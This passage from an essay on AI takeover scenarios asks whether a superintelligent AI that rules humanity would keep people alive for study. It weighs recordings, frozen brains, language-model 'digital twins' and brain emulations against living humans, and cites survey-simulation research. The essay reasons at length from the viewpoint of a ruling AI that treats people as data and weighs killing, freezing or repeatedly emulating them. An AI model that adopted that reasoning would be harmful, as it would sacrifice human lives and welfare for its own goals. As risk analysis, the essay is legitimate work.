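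The 21 digital layers hold about 4.75 gigabytes each, or about 100 gigabytes in total. That is 12 bytes for each person alive, enough for a name. An AI that had taken over the world's phones, hospitals and cameras would have far more data, including films of people who had no idea that anyone would use the films for this purpose.

Researchers can use old records to study new questions, as Levitt and List did with the output figures from Hawthorne more than eighty years after the experiments. But they could not change the lamps on a Wednesday instead, which would have separated the effect of the lighting from the effect of the day being Monday.

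The same limit would apply to an AI with perfect films of the whole twenty-first century. Suppose it wants to know how people would live if they no longer needed sleep. It has films of insomniacs, night nurses and parents of newborn babies, but these people still needed sleep and were tired from lack of it. To find out by experiment, the AI would need living people to receive a treatment that removed the need for sleep.

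For some questions, recordings would be better than living people. Because of the baseline problem, an AI that ruled openly would learn more about how people behaved before it took power from old records than from its subjects.

Recordings therefore weaken premise 2 most if the AI wants to know what humans were like. An AI that wants to know what humans would do under new conditions has more reason to keep some of them alive, but those are also the questions it would most want to answer by experiment.

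### Preserved brains and future questions

An AI might also store the people themselves. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI interested in its history might preserve human brains "in amber", or record in a file how our atoms used to be arranged. They mostly expect a superintelligence to simply kill everyone, but they do not rule out that it would keep such records. In the story they consider most plausible among those where humanity goes on living, distant aliens buy a copy of the records and run the people digitally for their own purposes, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not regard as a happy ending.

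In his replies to comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares also accepts that an AI might plausibly save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. But he argues that an AI can take the information humans contain without keeping anyone alive.

This matters most for an AI that keeps humans because it does not yet know what it will want to ask. Turchin argues that each person holds a lot of unique information, which may take few resources to preserve but be almost impossible to reconstruct once lost. But he also expects that an AI could store this information for billions of years, so it would not have to keep anyone alive to preserve it.

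The data the AI would have to store depends on the questions it might later ask. It could grow new human bodies from DNA alone, but the first generation would have no human parents, and their only language and customs would be those the AI taught them. To recover the people of 2020, with their memories and habits, it would need their brains. To recover a working city, it would need the brains of most of the inhabitants and would have to rebuild the streets and offices where they knew what to do.

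Nobody has shown that a preserved human brain keeps everything that matters. When brain-preservation researchers surveyed neuroscientists, the median estimate was a 40 per cent chance that a well-preserved brain would retain its long-term memories. Doctors typically gave a 25 per cent chance that anyone could ever revive a patient preserved this way. These estimates were about what is possible at all, so an AI could not assume that its greater skill would solve the problem.

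The AI could test whether freezing preserves people well enough by freezing a hundred of them, reviving them after a year and comparing them with people it had left alone. It would learn whether they still recognised their children and told the same jokes. It would have good reason to keep at least some people alive and unfrozen until the test succeeded. After that, frozen people would be as useful as living ones for most later questions, and they could not build a rival AI while frozen.

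In an online discussion, one person who hoped that an AI would spare humans argued that scanning brains would take too many resources for a very young AI. It might therefore have to keep people alive until a later stage, when it would have so much other matter that theirs would hardly be worth taking. Another participant answered that freezing brains or fixing them with chemicals should take very few resources compared with building apartments in space for everyone. If so, humans might be protected only until the AI could reliably preserve brains and had enough room to store them.

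Storage would still miss any data that people produce only by living. An AI that froze humanity in 2040 would not learn what people would have done in 2050, but it could thaw them a million years later and let them continue from where they had stopped. It would have reason to keep them awake only if it wanted the answer soon or doubted that they would carry on as before after such a long interruption. If it could run the scans on a computer, it might never need to thaw anyone.

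## Whether simulated people could replace living ones

A person whose scanned brain ran on a computer could react to new situations, unlike a film or a frozen body. The keeper could ask her questions nobody had asked while she was alive, and it would not need farms or villages to support her. Premise 2, that living humans are the best source of information about humans, would be false if simulations were accurate enough.

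Most simulations are much cruder than this. A statistical model describes how people's answers or actions correlate, without representing anyone's thoughts. It might record that churchgoers in their sixties usually vote, and generate imaginary people in the same proportions. A language model can imitate an individual. Researchers give it a description of a woman, or a transcript of an interview with her, and ask how she would answer a question. An emulation would reproduce the working of her brain in detail, so it should react as she would even to things that nobody has described in words. Researchers have built many statistical models and used language models to imitate many people, but nobody has emulated a human brain.

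A simpler statistical method can match language models at simulating survey respondents. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 language models as substitutes for respondents. The best scored 0.81 on the benchmark's overall measure. A copula, a statistical model that had learned from other respondents how answers go together, scored 0.82, and the real answers of the people being simulated scored 0.89.

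### Language models that play real people

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans by voice for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. A language model then used what each person had said to predict their answers to other questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey. A revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a model from 2026.

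| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts, such as age and race | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person's answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People gave the same answers two weeks later only 79.5 per cent of the time, so that is a more sensible target for a simulation than 100 per cent. The best simulation closed two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and that target. When the researchers removed 80 per cent of the interview, the accuracy of simulations based on the interview alone fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

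The simulations did much worse at predicting what people did with money. In the economic games, guessing that everyone would make the average choice came at least as close to people's actual choices as any simulation that relied on a description or transcript. The simulated players behaved too much like the selfish, calculating people in economics textbooks.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got more discouraging results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave a language model people's answers to over 500 questions to create a "digital twin" of each person. The same people then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article. The average correlation between people and their twins was about 0.20. The twins scored 0.748 on a scale where random answers scored 0.629 and perfect ones would have scored 1. Twins based on only 14 demographic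 facts scored 0.746.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) explain in *Item-Mean Surrogates* why a simulation can look accurate while capturing little about the person it simulates. If nearly everyone likes chocolate, a model that answers "yes" for everyone will be right most of the time but will miss the people who dislike it. They therefore subtracted the average answer to each question and studied how each person differed from it. In data where the same people had answered the same questions twice, 61 per cent of the variance in these differences was stable. Most of the stable part was specific to the question, like one person's dislike of chocolate. The language model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58 per cent.

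Training a language model on more human answers made it worse at recovering how particular people differed. In one dataset, this happened even though the spread of the simulated answers rose from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread. An AI that judged the simulation by how varied its people seemed would think it had improved.

Park's simulations probably did better because the model had more information relevant to the questions. The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Ahn and his co-authors found a similar pattern. Their language model recovered far more about individuals on questions about which policies they supported than on other questions. A keeper with lifelong recordings of everyone would have relevant information about nearly everything people ordinarily do, so it could presumably build much better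 twins. It would have less about things nobody had done yet.

An AI studying only how groups differ might not need any information about individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that a system using no interviews or individual training records got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3 per cent of the time.

### Centaur and its critics

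Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, trained a language model on more than ten million choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 psychological experiments. The model, also called Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the team compared them. Its training included a game about spaceships searching for treasure, and it still predicted people's choices when magic carpets replaced the spaceships. Nature published the work as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025).

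Predicting someone's next choice is easier than replacing them, however. Suppose a man repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. One pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and after fifty turns the odds swap. A model that always predicts he will repeat his last choice will be right on most turns, because he seldom switches. But if the model plays by itself, it will stay on the same machine even after the odds swap.

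Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, ran Centaur on this task and fed its own choices back to it. It adapted only weakly after the swap, and in some runs not at all. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur behaved much like humans when it ran on its own choices in a different slot-machine task. Namazova and colleagues tested it on that task too and found that it did not reproduce the main effect the task was designed to measure.

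A simulation that can predict a person's next choice only from their real previous choices does not replace a living person, because somebody has to keep making the real choices. The simulation could help the AI guess what people would do tomorrow, but not what they would have done if the AI had stopped keeping them alive ten years ago.

Other critics object to what Centaur leaves out. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without modelling the mental processes that produce it. That would not matter to a keeper that only wanted predictions, but a keeper that wanted to understand how humans think would need more than Centaur. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) notes that Centaur lacks visual, spatial and motor abilities, so a keeper could not use it to study how people learn to ski.

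Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) report a result more favorable to simulation in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*. They had an AI system invent theories of how people choose between two products and test them only on Centaur. After 25 rounds, they checked the surviving theories against ten experiments with real people. The best theory had an average squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for the two standard theories the system started from. Theories the system developed by experimenting on people had an error of 0.018, but they had an advantage because they came from the same ten experiments.

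Jagadish and colleagues argue that a simulator can be less accurate when it is used to choose between theories than when it is used to measure behaviour precisely, because it only has to be right where the theories disagree. They recommend returning to human participants when the remaining theories predict nearly the same thing, or when the experiments move away from the data the simulator was trained on. A keeper that followed this advice could do much of its early research without people and keep a few for the later stages.

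### Where simulations fail

Language models have trouble with new situations. People tend to stick with a preselected option, which psychologists call the default effect. Peng's simulated twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but none in a new one, probably because the classic experiment was in their training data. Reproducing the result of a famous experiment is therefore weak evidence that a simulation would behave like humans in one that nobody has run.

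Simulated people are also too alike. The twins' answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of 164 outcomes. In Park's study, simulations based on demographic facts varied 70 per cent as much as the humans, and those based on interviews and surveys varied 87 per cent as much. A keeper that relied on such simulations would underestimate how many humans are very generous, cruel or odd.

The twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. More information may partly correct this. In Park's study, the difference in accuracy between political groups was 7.9 percentage points with demographic facts alone and 5.2 with interviews and surveys. The groups also differed by 5.2 points in how consistently they answered the questions themselves.

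Simulations can also exaggerate how much people respond to an experiment. Even the simulations based on interviews and surveys overestimated the effects in Park's five experiments by a median factor of 4.9, although they ranked the effects well. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) matched each simulation with a real participant, showed both the same information, and found that the models had difficulty reproducing how the participants' beliefs changed. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found that language models can reproduce some stages of people's moral reasoning about healthcare but deviate systematically when the decision has consequences.

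These are faults of language models from the last few years, and a superintelligence could probably correct many of them. New situations are a more lasting problem, partly because evidence is lacking. If nobody has ever lived to 300, even a superintelligence has no record of how people live at that age.

### How many people a simulation could replace

Even an imperfect simulation can reduce the number of living people the AI needs. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) describes how to combine a few real measurements with many predictions.

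Suppose a keeper wants to know how much people give to charity on average. It measures n living people and simulates the same n people. It also simulates N others from the same population, for example from its archive. Its estimate is

average of the n people + λ × (average of the N simulations − average of the n people's simulations)

The weight λ depends on how closely real gifts follow simulated ones. If the simulations don't help predict real gifts, λ is zero and the keeper uses only the living people's average. If the simulated people all give too much by the same amount, the excess cancels because it appears in both averages inside the brackets.

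Let σ² be the variance in gifts between people, and ρ the correlation between a person's real gift and the simulated one. With the usual choice of λ, the variance of the estimate is about

σ² × [(1 − ρ²) ÷ n + ρ² ÷ N]

The simulation accounts for a share ρ² of the differences between people. The keeper can average that share over all N simulations, but it can average the remaining share, 1 − ρ², only over the n living people. If N is so large that the last term is negligible, each living person provides as much information as 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²) people would without the simulation.

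| Correlation ρ | One living person counts for | People needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.04 people | 960 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 people | 750 |
| 0.9 | 5 people | 190 |
| 0.99 | 50 people | 20 |

A twin that correlates at 0.2 with its human could replace very few people in a sample, which helps anyone whose survival depends on being useful. Other recent figures are also low. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) measured correlations between 0.11 and 0.40 in two experiments, on organ donation and green energy. Even at 0.40, adding simulations makes each living person only as informative as about 1.2 people without them. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026), one prediction method increased the effective sample size for average answers in a US health survey by 12.2 per cent. The effective sample size is the number of human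 subjects that would give the same precision without the simulations (*This human study did not involve human subjects*, 2026).

A superintelligence might do far better, but people's inconsistency could limit it. If only 61 per cent of the variance is stable, as in the data Ahn and his co-authors analysed, and nobody can predict the rest, ρ² cannot exceed 0.61. A living person would then never count for more than about 2.6. The limit would be higher for behaviour that people repeat more reliably, such as which hand they write with.

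The formula describes a keeper that does not trust its simulations until it has checked them. A simulation can have the right average without predicting any individual. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) points out that shuffling simulated answers between people would leave the average unchanged. If the keeper already knew that the average was right, it would not need living people to estimate it. But to know this, it would need to have compared the simulations with people, or to understand humans so well that it had little left to learn.

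### When conditions change

The correlation between simulated and real people can change when real people's circumstances change. Suppose the keeper has found a correlation of 0.9 for how much people save, so it measures 190 people instead of 1,000. It then gives everyone a treatment that lets them live to 300. The simulated people still save as if they will die at 80, and the correlation falls to 0.2.

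If the keeper doesn't notice and uses the old weight, its variance compared with using the living people alone is

1 + 0.9² − 2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.45

assuming that the spread of real and simulated savings stays the same and N is very large. The 190 people are now worth only about 131, so the keeper would have done better to ignore the simulations. Its estimate would at least be right on average, because it measured people who had received the treatment. If it had only compared the simulations with people before the treatment, its estimate could be wrong by any amount.

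Wang and colleagues met a similar problem when they applied a correction from one group of Americans to another. A correction carries over only if the simulation makes the same sort of errors in both groups, and data from the first group cannot show whether it does.

An AI with good simulations of people would still have a reason to keep some living people, but perhaps only a few thousand. If the simulated answers had a correlation of 0.99 with real ones, about 20 living people could replace 1,000 for any one question, and the same 20 could help with many questions.

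The keeper would also have the least need for people who live in ordinary circumstances. Its archive would describe millions of ordinary childhoods, jobs and marriages, so its simulations of ordinary life should be the most reliable. It would need living people mainly to check how humans behave in conditions that nobody has recorded, such as living to 300 or growing up without money, and people in those conditions would not be living representative lives. None of these papers draws this conclusion about an AI keeper, but it seems to follow from their advice to go back to humans when conditions change.

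However, people who run their own affairs also create new conditions by inventing machines and religions that the archive does not describe. An AI that wanted to know how such changes unfold would have to check its simulations against some people it had left alone.

### Emulating a brain

An emulation might cope with new situations better than a language model, because it would not depend on descriptions of what people have done. If it reproduced the way a man's neurons respond to one another, it should also reproduce how he would plan a 300-year life.

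Nobody is close to simulating a person. In 1986 biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Forty years later there is still no convincing simulation of everything the worm does. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not exactly how strongly they affect one another or how this changes as the worm learns.

In October 2024 an international team published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. A simple model based on this wiring correctly predicted some of the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Earlier in 2024, researchers had mapped roughly one cubic millimetre of human cortex in similar detail, which took 1,400 terabytes of images. A whole human brain is more than a million times larger,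 so imaging it the same way would take over a billion terabytes. A file with only the wiring would be much smaller.

A keeper could test an emulation the same way it could test freezing, by comparing the copy with the living original. It would need living people at least until it had finished testing.

If the emulation passed, the keeper could run experiments that are impossible with living people. For example, Pearl's student Joe left college and wondered what he would have earned with a degree. The keeper could copy a simulated Joe on the day he decided, let one copy leave and make the other stay, and compare their salaries. Both copies would have had the same parents, health and temperament, so no confounder from Joe's past could explain the difference. The simulated employers would have to be accurate too, but this would still be a better experiment than any the keeper could run on living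 students.

### Whether humans are too complex to simulate

*AI Needs Us?* argues that no simulation could replace humanity. The post starts from the remark that a map is not the territory and gives several reasons why an AI's map of humans would always be deficient.

In information theory, the Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces them. A million sevens in a row have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because the program has to contain nearly all of them. The post suggests that a human life may be like the random digits, so that a complete description would be as long as the life itself.

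Even if this is true, copying a life may still be possible, just as a cheap memory card can hold a million random digits. The post shows at most that a complete simulation of a person cannot be much simpler than the person, and an AI with a planet's worth of computers might accept that. Human lives are also repetitive, since people sleep every night and tell the same stories for years. An AI with the better kind of curiosity would not want the parts that are merely random.

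The post also appeals to Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which is that the only way to find the outcome of some processes is to go through every step. Wolfram's favourite example is a row of black and white cells, where a rule sets each cell's next colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Under one such rule, Rule 30, nobody knows a shortcut to finding the colour of the middle cell after a million steps.

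But a computer can go through the steps very quickly. Irreducibility rules out shortcuts, and a simulation that goes through every step does not take any. If human society is irreducible, an AI can find out how society will develop only by running something equally complicated, but that could be a simulation instead of living people.

The post's most interesting argument is about chaos, in which tiny differences grow into large ones. It cites a calculation that predicting the ninth collision of snooker balls would require accounting for the gravitational pull of somebody standing next to the table, and predicting the fifty-sixth would require accounting for every particle in the universe. An AI could never measure a whole society precisely enough to predict its history in detail.

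This is convincing as far as individual histories are concerned, but statistics can remain predictable. A short formula shows how. Start with any number x between 0 and 1, and repeatedly replace it with

4 × x × (1 − x)

A small error in the starting number roughly doubles at each step. Someone who knows the start to ten decimal places can predict about 33 steps, and each further decimal place adds only three or four more. But for almost every starting number, x is below 0.5 half of the time and below 0.1 about 20 per cent of the time. Someone can therefore predict these shares very accurately without being able to predict the fortieth number.

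Similarly, a keeper that wants to know how often democracies collapse doesn't have to predict which president will lose which election. It can simulate a thousand countries from slightly different starting points and count the collapses. If the simulated people are realistic enough, chaos doesn't make the count unreliable.

Chaos is a better reason for the AI to run many simulations than to keep humanity alive. Living people would give it less information about the different ways history could go, because it would see only one history, as with the Industrial Revolution.

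The post's argument is stronger for rare events. If simulated people sometimes started a world religion, the AI couldn't easily check whether they did so as often as real people, because it would have very few real cases to compare. Keeping everyone alive would add new cases only slowly, but the AI would have no other way to get them.

An AI that wants to know what humanity will actually do next would also need living humans, because simulations show only what humanity might do. Musk's AI, which wants to see where humanity will go, could have this interest. The unpredictability of history gives such an AI a reason to keep people alive, and preferably to let them decide things for themselves. But it would have to care about this humanity in particular, and an AI that simply wanted to understand how societies develop would not.

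### The energy a person uses

A human body runs on about 100 watts. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, Yudkowsky and Soares multiply this by eight billion people to get 800 gigawatts. They accept that this would be tiny for an AI that could harvest stars, but expect the AI to prefer other uses for the power. If one of those uses is simulating people, the AI has to compare the power a living person uses with the power needed to simulate one.

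Nobody knows how much computing an emulation needs, because nobody knows how much of the brain's detail matters. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published estimates for different levels of detail. Chips made for AI now perform very roughly 10¹² simple operations per second for each watt. The last column shows how efficient computers would have to become for an emulation to use less power than a body.

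| What the emulation reproduces | Operations per second | Power with current chips | Efficiency needed to match a body |
|---|---|---|---|
| When each neuron fires | 10¹⁸ | 1 megawatt | 10¹⁶ operations per second per watt |
| Electrical activity inside neurons | 10²² | 10 gigawatts | 10²⁰ |
| Their chemistry as well | 10²⁵ | 10 terawatts | 10²³ |

At the simplest level, computers would have to become 10,000 times more efficient, which is a little over 13 doublings. A superintelligence might manage that. The second level may be out of reach for ordinary computers. At 10²⁰ operations per joule, each operation can use only 10⁻²⁰ joules. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so each operation could erase only about three bits, and ordinary arithmetic erases far more. The keeper would need very cold computers or ones that hardly ever erase anything. If an emulation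 has to include this much detail, a living body is a very efficient way to run a person.

This comparison understates the energy a living person uses, though, because 100 watts covers only food. In 2020 humanity also used roughly 2,300 watts per person to run homes, cars and factories. A keeper that wanted representative lives would have to supply that too, so the simplest kind of emulation would need computers only about 400 times more efficient than today's to match a living person's energy use.

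The keeper could also switch an emulation off between questions, which it cannot do with a living person. A body uses about as much energy in a year as a one-megawatt emulation uses in 53 minutes. If an accurate emulation ran on one megawatt, the keeper would save energy by emulating someone it wanted to talk to for only half an hour a year. But if it wanted to watch them live a whole life, the living person would use far less energy.

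Language models use much less energy than either. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text question to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, which a human body uses in about nine seconds. A question that included the transcript of a two-hour interview would use more, but even a hundred times as much energy would keep a person alive for only a quarter of an hour. Where language models are accurate enough, the keeper would have no good reason to keep a person alive just to answer questions.

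### If the simulated people are conscious

Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for the harm an AI could do to conscious beings inside its own computations. *AI Needs Us?* mentions this and quotes a passage about the "simming problem" from Iain Banks's novel *The Hydrogen Sonata*. Banks imagines simulators who can get useful answers only by modelling people in such detail that the simulated people hope and suffer too. Switching off the simulation once it had served its purpose would then be genocide.

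The post lists this as one difficulty with replacing humans with simulations. It would be a difficulty for an AI that cared about conscious beings, but such an AI would presumably have better reasons to be kind to humans. An AI that valued people only as a source of data could switch off a simulated city as readily as it could stop feeding a real one.

Whether simulated people would be conscious probably depends on how they work. Hardly anyone would think that a copula, which is a formula for how survey answers go together, is conscious. People disagree about whether language models could be conscious, and a model that answers one survey question as a particular woman would does very little of what her brain does. An emulation of her brain has the strongest claim, because it would do nearly everything her brain does. Many philosophers think this would be enough for consciousness, while others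 think consciousness requires a living body. Asking the emulation would not help, because the original woman would have said that she was conscious, and an accurate copy would say the same whether or not it was true.

If emulations are conscious, it matters how they live, and the keeper would again have to decide how natural to make their lives. Some of the earlier reasons for keeping lives natural would still apply. An emulated shopper needs shops and other customers, and she might behave very differently if she knew she was an emulation. But the keeper would have less reason to leave her undisturbed, because it could always go back to a saved copy. It could restart her from the same day a thousand times and have her son die in a different way each time, to study how a mother grieves. It would need only one undisturbed run of that day for comparison, and could then save the results and switch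 the emulation off.
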